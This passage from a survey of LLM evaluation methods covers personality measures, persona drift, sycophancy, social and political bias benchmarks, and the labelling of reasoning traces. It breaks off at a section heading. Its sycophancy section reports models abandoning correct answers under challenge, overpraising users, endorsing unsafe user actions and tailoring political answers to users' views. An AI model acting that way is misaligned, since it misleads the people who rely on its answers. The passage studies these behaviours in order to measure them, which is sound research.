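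Most of the gaps for neuroticism were in the same direction, with thirteen models scoring lower on the questionnaire than on their decisions. GLM-5 had the largest gap, scoring 1.08 on the questionnaire and 3.39 on its decisions. This could be because the self-descriptions are flattering, or because a choice that reflects anxiety in a person reflects something else in a model. Checking the scenarios on people can't rule out the second explanation.

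### Adherence and drift

Yang and colleagues also told the models to play characters who were high or low on one trait, with target scores of 4 and 2. They measured adherence as the average distance from the target, so lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.31 points away on the questionnaire and 0.54 away in its decisions. Decisions were further from the target than questionnaire answers for 12 of the 14 models, so a questionnaire usually makes a persona prompt look more effective than it is.

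A model that always scored 3, whatever role it was given, would be 1 point away from both targets. Qwen3 1.7B did only slightly better, at 0.94 and 0.92 points away. The measure also penalizes overshooting. A model told to be very sociable is 1 point away if it scores 5, even though it clearly followed the instruction, so researchers should also report the direction of the error.

Asking models to name their assigned traits, link them to the situation and plan a consistent action reduced the average gap between their questionnaire answers and their decisions by 21% across 13 models. In a comparison on seven models, this method reduced the gap by 0.42 points, and only reminding them of the persona reduced it by 0.33. Some of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from models not applying a description they can report accurately. The comparison used only one run for each condition, so the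 difference between the two methods could be noise.

Drift is a change in adherence over a conversation. Yang and colleagues cite work from 2025 by Bhandari and colleagues, who found that models in long discussions slipped back towards a neutral manner. One way to measure this is to calculate how far the model has returned to its default by turn $k$:

$$R_k = \frac{s_k - t}{b_k - t}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the rated score at that turn, $t$ is the target, and $b_k$ is the score at the same turn of a matching conversation in which the model has no role. Suppose the target for sociability is 4, the default is 3, and the model scores 3.9, 3.6 and 3.3 at turns 1, 10 and 20. It has moved 10%, 40% and 70% of the way from the target back to the default. A model that scored 3 throughout would show no drift, but only because it never took on the role.

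Measuring the default at every turn is important because a conversation that moves from holiday plans to tax forms may become less sociable whether or not the model is playing a role. The formula becomes unreliable when the role is close to the default, because the denominator approaches zero. Researchers also have to choose what the user writes. A fixed script keeps conversations comparable but may stop making sense after an unexpected reply. A simulated user can respond sensibly to such a reply, but may also play along and help keep the model in character.

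### Sycophancy under three definitions

Sycophancy loosely means telling users what they want to hear. Researchers use the term for several behaviours, and a model can show one without the others. For example, a model that replies "What a brilliant question! But the answer is still 7" flatters the user without changing its answer.

| Definition | Instrument | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a correct answer under pressure | Challenge the model's answer | Share of correct answers abandoned, minus the share that change without a challenge |
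| Excess praise | Ask for feedback on the same essay, described as the user's or a stranger's | Difference in how favourable the feedback is |
| Protecting the user's self-image | Describe a conflict in which the user may be at fault | How often the model sides with the user, minus how often people do |

*Changing a correct answer.* *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which the bare question "are you sure?" changed 46% of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. A change can correct a wrong answer, so the overall rate of change can differ from the rate for correct answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and, after the challenge, changes 20 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones. It has changed 30% of all its answers and 25% of its correct ones. If a neutral request to answer again would have changed 5% of the correct answers, the challenge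 accounts for 20 of those 25 percentage points.

The form of the challenge matters too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* examines SycEval, a benchmark that uses scripted objections at four levels of strength and varies when they come. The paper also cites work which found that phrasing the user's message as a question or an assertion substantially changes how sycophantic a model appears. SYCON Bench follows longer arguments and, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position. A model might resist one strong objection but give in to ten mild ones, so a test with a single challenge can miss sycophancy.

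*Excess praise.* Warm feedback on a good essay is accurate, so counting compliments can't show whether a model praises too much. Researchers can hold quality constant by giving the model the same essay with two different descriptions of its author and comparing the feedback. But a model that overpraises everyone equally would show no difference, so they would also need to compare its feedback with that of experienced teachers. Raters should not see the description of the author.

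*Protecting the user's self-image.* The ELEPHANT benchmark measures what its designers call social sycophancy, or excessive validation of how users want to see themselves. In related work on advice about personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. Comparing AI systems with people gives "excessive" a meaning, but it assumes that people's answers are the right standard. People may be too harsh when advising strangers or too kind when advising friends. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) takes a psychometric approach to social sycophancy.

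There is little evidence on whether the three definitions rank models in the same order. ImpactBench's rankings differed between its component benchmarks, but these cover much more than sycophancy. A direct test would run the same models through all three instruments, correlate the rankings, and repeat each instrument to check that its ranking is stable. A weak correlation between stable rankings would mean that "sycophancy" refers to several tendencies, and that a developer could reduce one without affecting the others.

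Such a test would also need trustworthy scoring. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites the concern that researchers usually score sycophancy with an automated judge whose scores nobody has compared with human perceptions. This matters more for praise and validation, which depend on how people perceive them, than for changed answers, which software can often check against a known solution.

### Personality read from self-descriptions

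Psychologists have long asked readers to judge strangers' personalities from short texts. Körner, Osterholz and Egloff used this method in the Mainz University study, published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. Besides completing the questionnaires, seven models and 70 people answered open questions about their interests, their hopes for the future and how they behave under stress. Each model produced ten texts and each person produced one, for a total of 140. Ten people and six chatbots then rated the writers' personalities and guessed whether each text came from a person or a model.

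The human raters scored the models' texts higher than the human texts on every trait, especially emotional stability. This fits the flattering profiles from the models' own questionnaires but only weakly confirms them, because both come from the models' descriptions of themselves. An assistant that writes "I stay calm under stress" will look calm to a reader who has only that text. The higher scores on every trait could also reflect raters' good general impression of fluent writing. The 70 model texts came from only seven models, some of them old, such as GPT-3.5.

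People identified the source correctly 83% of the time and chatbots 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The two best chatbots, Gemma and Gemini, did about as well as the average person. Both groups tended to guess "human" too often. People mostly cited the length and the stilted, technical language of the models' texts.

Removing the models' names does not keep raters blind if these clues let most readers tell which texts a machine wrote. Researchers can record each rater's guess about who wrote a text, then check whether machine texts mistaken for human ones get different scores from those recognized as machine-written. The chatbots also rated the human writers higher on openness and self-esteem than the human raters did, so people and models can be compared fairly only if the same raters score both.

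### Separating the model from the genre and the prompt

A condolence letter sounds warmer than a list of tax deadlines whoever writes it, so readers will rate a model as warmer if its sample contains more condolence letters. Giving every model the same prompts removes this difference between samples, but each model's average score still depends on which prompts the researchers chose.

Researchers can estimate the effect of genre by having people reply to the same prompts as the models, with the same length limit. If people's condolence letters are as warm as the models', the warmth comes from the genre. To claim that one model is warmer than another by default, researchers also need to show that it is warmer in each of several genres. Such differences may not hold across genres. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues, which found that the relation between a model's self-reported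 personality and the personality people perceived varied with the task.

A statistical model can then divide the variation in ratings among its sources. Let $\sigma_m^2$ be the variance between models, $\sigma_{mp}^2$ the variance from models responding differently to particular prompts, and $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining noise. If every model answers the same $n_p$ prompts and $n_r$ readers rate each reply, the reliability of the differences between models is

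$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mp}^2/n_p + \sigma_e^2/(n_p n_r)}.$$

Suppose the three variances are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, and the team can afford 40 ratings per model. With four prompts and ten readers for each reply, the reliability is 0.47. With 20 prompts and two readers for each reply, it is 0.75. Extra readers don't show how a model would answer other prompts, so when models respond unevenly to prompts, the team should usually add prompts rather than readers.

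## Social and political bias

Calling a model "biased" implies that its text departs from some standard, so anyone who measures bias has to say what unbiased text would look like. Researchers use "bias" for at least four constructs, each with its own harm and its own idea of neutrality.

| Construct | Example | Possible harm | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped association | A model gives "she is a nurse" a higher probability than "he is a nurse" | Its text repeats and reinforces stereotypes | No preference for the stereotyped version |
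| Unequal treatment | A model recommends a loan for only one of two applicants who differ only in name | People lose money, jobs or help | The same decision when only the group changes |
| Demeaning content | A reply likens older workers to animals | Insult and exclusion | No such content |
| Political slant | A model argues better for one party's policies than for another's | Unfair influence on users' views | Disputed |

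Some of these standards conflict with accuracy. Most nurses are women, so a model that predicts text well will assign a higher probability to "she" when the text is about a nurse. That difference could reflect the actual proportion of women in nursing, a prejudice or both. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) cites an older criticism by Blodgett and colleagues that papers often measure "bias" without specifying who is harmed or why.

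A model can also do well on one construct and badly on another. Basu and Chakraborty gave several models three loan applications with similar finances but different names and places of worship. Claude Haiku always chose the Lutheran applicant when the prompt mentioned California in 1970, and always chose the Hindu applicant when it mentioned Dearborn in 2024. A test of stereotypes about Lutherans or Hindus might show nothing unusual, but any applicant would object to this treatment. The researchers describe these cases as exploratory, and the models had to choose one applicant each time.

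### Sentence pairs

Many early tests of stereotyped association compare two sentences. CrowS-Pairs, from 2020, uses pairs that differ mainly in the group they mention. As Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, explain, its scoring adds up the log-probabilities of the words that both sentences share:

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{u \in U} \log P(u \mid U_{\setminus u}, M).$$

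$U$ is the set of shared words, $U_{\setminus u}$ is that set without the word $u$, and $M$ is the part that differs. Leaving $M$ out of the sum prevents a sentence from scoring lower just because it names a rarely mentioned group. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher, and 50% is neutral.

StereoSet, from 2021, offers a stereotyped, a counter-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation. The unrelated one checks whether the model understands the context at all.

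Blodgett and colleagues showed in 2021 that many items in such benchmarks don't clearly express a stereotype. In other items, the two sentences differed in more than the group they mentioned, or the groups didn't form a sensible pair. For example, one sentence might say that a Swedish man owned a boat and the other that a Kenyan man did. A preference for the Swedish version shows that the model associates Sweden with boats, but it is hard to say whom this harms or why 50% would be the right score.

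Basu and Chakraborty adapted StereoSet for chat models by asking which option "most people would consider typical". Six models tested in detail chose the stereotyped option 70% to 80% of the time, though the researchers accept that this may measure knowledge of stereotypes. Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 raised the rate for all six models by up to 9 percentage points, and the increase was clear for four. The higher rate could be correct if people held more stereotypes in 1990. Describing an observer as unlike "you" instead of like "you" raised DeepSeek v3.2's rate by 13 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by only 0.1. An increase from this change is harder to justify as a correct answer.

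### Questions with no answer in the text

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), published in 2022, consists of questions about short passages. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man in a phone shop, followed by the question "Who couldn't use the new phone?" The passage doesn't include that information, so the correct answer is "unknown". Another version adds a sentence that provides the answer, which contradicts the stereotype in half of these cases.

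When the passage contains the answer, the bias score is

$$s_{\text{DIS}} = 2\left(\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{not "unknown"}}}\right) - 1,$$

which runs from −1 to 1. For ambiguous passages, researchers calculate the same quantity and multiply it by the error rate:

$$s_{\text{AMB}} = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left[2\left(\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{not "unknown"}}}\right) - 1\right].$$

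Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 15 and the opposite answer to 5. The part in brackets is 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5, and the score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. For ambiguous passages, the score always equals the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of opposite answers, divided by the total number of questions, here (15 − 5)/100.

A model that made 10 guesses following the stereotype and 10 going against it would score 0, even though all 20 were groundless. A model that guessed only twice, following the stereotype both times, would score 0.02. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy alongside the bias score, although accuracy on BBQ can reflect reasoning ability. They also need to test both ambiguous and unambiguous passages, because a model that always answered "unknown" would score perfectly on the ambiguous ones.

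### When an even-handed model doesn't score zero

Some bias scores are above zero even for a model with no preference. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, gave six models 12,000 items based on Reddit posts in four languages and asked them to choose between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped version. If a model picks the stereotyped version $X$ times in $k$ tries, the item's score is

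$$B = \frac{2\,|X - k/2|}{k}.$$

An even split gives 0 and a unanimous choice gives 1. But a fair coin tossed ten times lands five heads and five tails only 24.6% of the time, and because of the absolute value, every other result counts as positive. For an even number of tries, the average score of a coin is

$$\mathbb{E}[B] = \frac{1}{2^k}\binom{k}{k/2}.$$

With ten tries the average is 252/1024, or 0.246. A reader who took 0 as neutral would conclude that the coin was biased. More tries reduce the problem but don't remove it, since the average would still be 0.08 with 100 tries.

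In Sun's results, all three open-weight models averaged above 0.246 in every language, while the proprietary models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were below it in 11 of 12 cases. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the proprietary models did better, because the score doesn't show the direction of bias. A model scores 1 whether it makes ten stereotyped choices or ten counter-stereotyped ones.

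A score below 0.246 means that a model's choices split more evenly than independent coin tosses would, but not that the model is fairer than one choosing at random. A model that always picked the first option could get such a score without reading the items, if the researcher showed each order equally often. Sun did balance the order of the options, and recommends checking whether repeated answers depend on each other.

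Removing the absolute value would restore the direction and put neutrality at zero, but then opposite preferences on different items could cancel out. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, shows how this can mislead people who compare languages. Ten open models read 362 English items, most of them from StereoSet and BBQ, and machine translations into seven languages. Each item's score was

$$SS = \frac{e^{\ell(s^+)}}{e^{\ell(s^+)} + e^{\ell(s^-)}},$$

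where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the stereotyped ($s^+$) or counter-stereotyped ($s^-$) version. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

The average was 0.536 in English and lower in all 70 pairings of a model with another language. The largest drops were in Hindi (0.030) and Swahili (0.029), whereas rewording the English items typically moved the average by 0.008. An auditor could easily conclude that the models are less biased in Hindi.

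But individual items scored as far from 0.5 after translation as they had in English. Suppose four items score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 in English, for an average of 0.55, and 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 in Hindi, for an average of 0.50. The model's preference on each item is equally strong in both languages, but its direction has reversed on the second item. Kumar found that items' English scores correlated at 0.23 with their translated scores, compared with 0.48 with their scores after rewording in English.

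Bad translations explain little of the drop, which was almost as large for faithful ones. Kumar could not rule out that the models share some sensitivity to the wording of the translations. Translation also made some items unusable. For example, Kumar removed 14 items whose two versions became identical in Swahili, because Swahili pronouns don't mark gender. Writing new items directly in each language can also give misleading results. The models Basu and Chakraborty tested almost never chose the stereotyped option on items written in Swahili, probably because they didn't understand the language well enough.

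### Two tests of the same stereotypes

Felkner and colleagues tested whether different instruments agree when they cover exactly the same stereotypes, using a set that LGBTQ+ people had contributed through a survey. One instrument scored sentence pairs by probability. The other was an entailment task, in which a model given "Riley is nonbinary" had to judge whether "Riley is just confused" follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The unbiased answer is always "neither".

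The researchers calculated a bias score from the entailment probabilities in eight ways. Across 18 versions of six models, the score that most closely matched the sentence-pair score shared only a third of its variation ($R^2$ = 0.328). Training BERT Large Cased on news about LGBTQ+ people lowered its sentence-pair score from 71% to 59%, more than halfway to neutral. The same training raised one of its entailment scores from 63% to 80%, so a developer who checked only the sentence pairs would have thought the training had worked.

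This disagreement doesn't show which instrument was wrong. The entailment scores also often disagreed with each other, and only five of the 28 pairs had an $R^2$ above 0.5. The models were small and date from 2018 and 2019, so the exact figures may not apply to current chatbots. The result is still a good reason not to treat a single stereotype score as a model's level of bias.

### Association tests from psychology

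The implicit association test measures how quickly people sort words. Someone who sorts faster when "maths" shares a key with "male" than when it shares a key with "female" presumably associates maths with male. Language models have no comparable reaction time, so the Word Embedding Association Test (2017) used distances between the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) instead uses the probability that a model continues a prompt with a given word.

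Their prompt says that two words are associated, gives one of them and leaves the other for the model to fill in. For a word $t$ such as "algebra", let $p(a, t)$ be the probability of continuing with $a$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the words in the test add up to 1. The word's score is the average probability of a list of male words, $\bar{p}_{\text{male}}$, minus the average for a list of female words, $\bar{p}_{\text{female}}$:

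$$s(t) = \bar{p}_{\text{male}}(t) - \bar{p}_{\text{female}}(t).$$

The test takes the average score of the maths words, subtracts the average score of the arts words, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of all these scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{maths}} - \bar{s}_{\text{arts}}}{\sigma_s}.$$

A positive $d$ means that the model associates maths with men more strongly than it associates the arts with men. By convention, a $d$ of 0.8 is a large effect, but this refers to how consistently the scores of the maths and arts words differ. If every maths word scored 0.001 and every arts word scored 0, $d$ would be 2, although the difference in probability would be tiny.

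Three models showed all ten associations that earlier studies had found in people, including more pleasant associations for European American names than for African American ones. Hodel and colleagues also tested predictive validity, which earlier association scores had mostly lacked. Mistral-7B-Instruct rated the pleasantness of about 400 words from 1 to 5, and these ratings correlated at 0.73 with scores from the association method.

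That is a strong correlation, but it provides little evidence about social bias because most of the words had nothing to do with social groups. The other predictive tests used film reviews. Ratings that people had given the same words decades earlier predicted the model's ratings better than measurements of the model did, with a correlation of 0.89. A more relevant test would check whether a model with stronger associations between race and unpleasantness also writes worse references for Black users or gives them worse advice.

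### Political questionnaires

Political slant is harder to measure because people disagree about where the centre is. Many researchers have used the Political Compass Test, in which respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements on a four-point scale. The answers give two scores between −10 and 10, an economic one (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian).

The test's owners don't publish the scoring rule. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting weights to the resulting scores. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. On average, an economic statement can move the economic score by 1.11 points, and a social statement can move the social score by 0.47.

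Random answers average out to the exact centre, so a small model that can't understand the statements can look like a moderate, especially if researchers average over many runs. A single random run would typically miss the centre by a couple of points on the economic axis. A model that agrees with every statement can land well away from the centre, because the test scores agreement as a political position. As with personality questionnaires, researchers need to separate response bias from opinion.

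Even a genuine score of zero may not match the average voter, because the test has barely changed since 2001 and the political centre differs between countries and decades. Debevc and colleagues gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 configurations, in 14 languages. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, as earlier studies had found for other models. But the scores were significantly affected by the wording of the instructions, the language, the answer format, and whether the model was asked to write out its reasoning before choosing.

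Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoid questionnaires altogether. They propose that a fair model should find texts from all parties equally predictable. They measure this with perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

Higher perplexity means the text is less predictable for the model. Across ten models and 37 languages, texts from far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than those from social-democratic parties.

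Equal perplexity across parties' texts is a questionable test of political slant. A party's texts might have higher perplexity because their vocabulary is unusual or because they are rare in the training data, and a model could still summarise the party's views fairly. But Lerner and Yvon found that perplexity correlated with translation quality. Translating some parties' texts worse than others' is unequal treatment, whatever political opinions the model's outputs express.

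### Prompts that lean before the model does

Few real conversations resemble a questionnaire, so researchers increasingly ask open questions and have LLM judges place the replies between two opposing positions. But the questions themselves can introduce a slant. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compares two ways of writing them. One inserts a topic into a fixed template, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" The other has a language model write natural-sounding prompts, using real ones as examples.

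GPT 5.4 mini answered both sets, and three judges from other developers scored its replies from −2 to 2. On climate change, negative scores meant greater urgency, and replies to supposedly neutral requests for information averaged −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with model-written prompts. The templates inserted the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which suggests that a response is needed. Across 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, the replies were on average 0.48 points from the midpoint with templates and 0.07 with model-written prompts. The judges agreed closely on both sets (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 and 0.82), so noisy scoring is unlikely to explain the difference.

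The model-written prompts may give the better estimate, since people found them about as realistic as real prompts and more realistic than the templates. But Chalkidis had too few real prompts to check how the model would answer them, and model-written prompts that are phrased in a balanced way may draw unusually balanced replies. The midpoint itself is debatable, because an accurate reply won't score zero if the evidence favours one side of a factual dispute. Chalkidis uses the word "stance" instead of "bias" to avoid implying that any departure from the midpoint is a fault.

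Real users' questions are often politically loaded. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions in the vocabulary of opposing sides, for example using "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative also moved its answers towards the user's side.

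Shifting answers to match a user's politics is close to sycophancy, and an average score can hide it. A model that told liberals and conservatives what each wanted to hear could score exactly in the middle. Researchers who want to know what users will read need to report how much the answers shift as well as their average position.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic define political bias

Two companies published their own definitions within five weeks of each other in late 2025.

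| | OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) | Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 questions: 100 topics, each asked from five political angles | 1,350 pairs of opposing requests: 150 topics and nine types of task |
| What the judge scores | One reply at a time | Even-handedness across the two replies in a pair, plus two further measures |
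| What counts as bias | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Helping one side more than the other, with separate measures for opposing perspectives and refusals |
| Main judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Best possible score | 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 100% |

OpenAI compares each reply with a standard of objectivity, while Anthropic's main measure compares replies with each other. Suppose a model gives an angry liberal answer to an angry liberal question, and an equally angry conservative answer to an angry conservative question. Compared with each other, the replies could seem even-handed, but OpenAI's judge should mark down both for amplifying the user's slant. Now suppose a model writes three good paragraphs for one side and a few adequate bullet points for the other,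 both in a calm tone. Anthropic's judge should detect the difference, but a judge that sees one reply at a time may find nothing wrong with either.

OpenAI's bias scores are hard to interpret on their own. The company reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. But even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, didn't score zero. Either those answers contain some bias or the rubric penalises legitimate content. Reporting each model's distance from the reference score would make the results easier to interpret.

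Language models that judge political bias often place balanced text off-centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges a deliberately balanced reply, and they did not score it exactly at the centre, although their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91). Researchers using such judges should include replies known to be balanced and measure other replies relative to those scores.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on how rarely people discuss politics. If 1% of replies were political, an overall rate of 0.01% could still mean bias in 1% of them. Emotionally charged test prompts produced more bias, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones.

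Anthropic tested six models and reported these even-handedness scores:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their companies' usual system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without any. Anthropic says that system prompts can appreciably change the results. GPT-5 might therefore score differently in a product that gives it a system prompt, and part of the gap between its score and Claude's could come from this difference in setup.

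### A second judge and a disagreement about the definition

Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a subsample to check its judge. The two judges agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, but most pairs passed, so they would often have agreed by chance. If both judges passed 90% of pairs, chance alone would give 82% agreement, and 92% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.56. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, which Anthropic takes to show that models are more consistent than people. But models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

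The judges' scores for whole models had a correlation of 0.86, though this is based on only six models. The scores differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's appendix, GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs that Claude marked as uneven. In some of these pairs, one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, without doing what the user had asked. In others, one side got clearer and better-supported arguments.

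That looks more like a disagreement about the construct than random error. The rubric requires similar depth and quality, and the judges weighted them differently. More careful instructions might reduce the disagreement, but people would have to decide whether a polite non-answer counts as fair. The judges had more opportunities to disagree about Llama 4, which had many uneven pairs, than about Gemini, which had almost none.

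*Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's rubric in several languages and reports that neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing perspectives 46% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 35% of the time. A high rate could still hide a slant if most of the caveats appeared in replies for one side, so *Clash of Languages* subtracts the amount of hedging in replies for a position from the amount in replies against it.

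### Companies that grade themselves

Anthropic's more recent scores are so close to the maximum that differences of a point or two between models mean little. *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives April 2026 figures of 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7. In the system cards published with later models, Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives, and that Sonnet 5 performed about as well as earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity. Acknowledging opposing perspectives more often isn't always better, since someone who asks for a persuasive speech may not want a list of objections.

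OpenAI and Anthropic each chose the definition of bias, wrote the prompts, supplied the main judge model and decided which results to publish. The most obvious worry is that the judge may favour its own company's models, but this is also the easiest to test, by having people or another company's model do the judging. Anthropic's results show no crude favouritism, because its judge scored Gemini and Grok slightly higher than Claude.

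The choice of definition is harder to check. Anthropic had trained Claude towards even-handedness since early 2024 and put similar principles in Claude's hidden instructions, so a test of even-handedness was likely to suit Claude. OpenAI found its five kinds of bias by analysing its models' replies, but the reference answers that guided its grading rubric illustrate its own rules for model behaviour. A company should test for what it is trying to achieve, but a high score then shows that the model meets the company's own standard, which critics may reject. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

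Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, which makes outside checks like *Clash of Languages* possible. The best further check would be to have people from across the political spectrum rate a sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them. If conservatives and liberals disagreed about which pairs were even-handed, that would be an important finding that a single average score would not show.

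### Neutrality as a condition for federal contracts

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that barred US federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". In *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, Roytburg (2025) reports that the order named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. Anthropic published its even-handedness evaluation four months later, after the White House's AI adviser had publicly accused the company of pushing liberal ideology. Roytburg notes that Anthropic had begun training its models for even-handedness well before the order.

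The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, then drafted a contract clause on AI. Large technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, had major concerns about the draft, and its "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued a version for immediate use around 1 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Some who had commented on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Later that month, the Pentagon issued its own guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon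 issues guidance on AI procurements*).

An agency that enforced neutrality with a test would have to choose among the definitions above, and the choice could decide who gets a contract. If an agency had required 90% on Anthropic's measure in November 2025, GPT-5 would have failed with 89%, although OpenAI described the same model as close to objective on ordinary prompts. Adding hidden instructions might have changed the result. Llama 4 would probably have scored higher with GPT-5 as the judge, because GPT-5 accepted pairs that Claude rejected.

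"Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" can also require different answers. When parties disagree about a matter of fact, a reply that follows the evidence may favour one of them. A reply halfway between them may be wrong, because the midpoint depends on the parties' positions rather than on the evidence. An agency could reduce this problem by testing factual questions for accuracy and testing for even-handedness only in disputes about values, but it would still need a rule for questions that involve both, such as how much to spend on cutting emissions.

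## Reasoning style in written reasoning traces

Many language models write a reasoning trace before they answer, which is text that works towards the answer and often runs to thousands of tokens. Researchers label traces to find out whether a model checks its work, abandons failed attempts or splits a problem into parts, and whether these habits are associated with better answers. The labels describe the text, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

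### Units, labels and counts

Coders must first choose what unit of a trace to label. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) gave each whole trace one label for its reasoning style. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) split traces at blank lines, and 82.2% of the resulting steps got exactly one label. Splitting 100 of the traces by sentence instead produced about 1.63 times as many steps but broadly the same patterns.

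Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, also split traces at blank lines, then split passages longer than about 220 tokens at words such as "Now", "Wait" and "Then". Under that rule, wording can determine where a unit begins before anyone has judged what the passage does. They allowed one label per unit, which makes agreement easy to calculate but forces a choice when a passage both finds an error and fixes it. Chen and colleagues let coders apply every label that fitted.

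As with demeaning text, the counting rule can change which model scores higher. If one model's trace has 10 checks in 100 steps and another's has 5 in 20, the first has more checks, but they make up a smaller share of its steps (10% versus 25%). *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behaviour only once per response, so the two models would score the same.

Researchers can also count how often one type of reasoning step follows another. Huang and colleagues merged neighbouring segments with the same label, then counted the changes between labels. When models fixed bugs, they moved from diagnosis to a repair plan 80% of the time, and from a repair plan back to diagnosis 59% of the time. When they wrote new code, they mostly alternated between planning and checking.

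### Six lines under two schemes

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The table shows an invented trace for this problem, labelled under two schemes. The keyword scheme labels a line as backtracking if it contains "wait" and as checking if it contains "let me check". The functional scheme labels a line according to what it does. Neither scheme labels plain calculation.

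| Line | Text | By keyword | By function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'll count the multiples of 3, then the multiples of 5. | None | Setting subgoals |
| 2 | There are 33 and 20, so the answer is 53. | None | None |
| 3 | Wait, 15 is in both lists. | Backtracking | Checking |
| 4 | Taking off the 6 multiples of 15 gives 47. | None | Backtracking |
| 5 | Let me check the question. It asks about 1 to 100. | Checking | Recalling |
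| 6 | For 1 to 15, this method gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, and listing them also gives 7. | None | Checking |

The schemes agree only on line 2, and their kappa is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Each yields one case of backtracking, but on different lines. A researcher who recorded only whether each behaviour occurred somewhere in the trace would find checking and backtracking under both schemes and miss the disagreement about where they occurred.

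The choice of unit also affects the labels here. If lines 3 and 4 formed one paragraph, the keyword label would be right, because the paragraph would contain both the recognition of the error and its correction. Line 5 is borderline because even a careful coder could argue that it checks the answer against the question, so a codebook would need a rule for it.

### Where the categories come from

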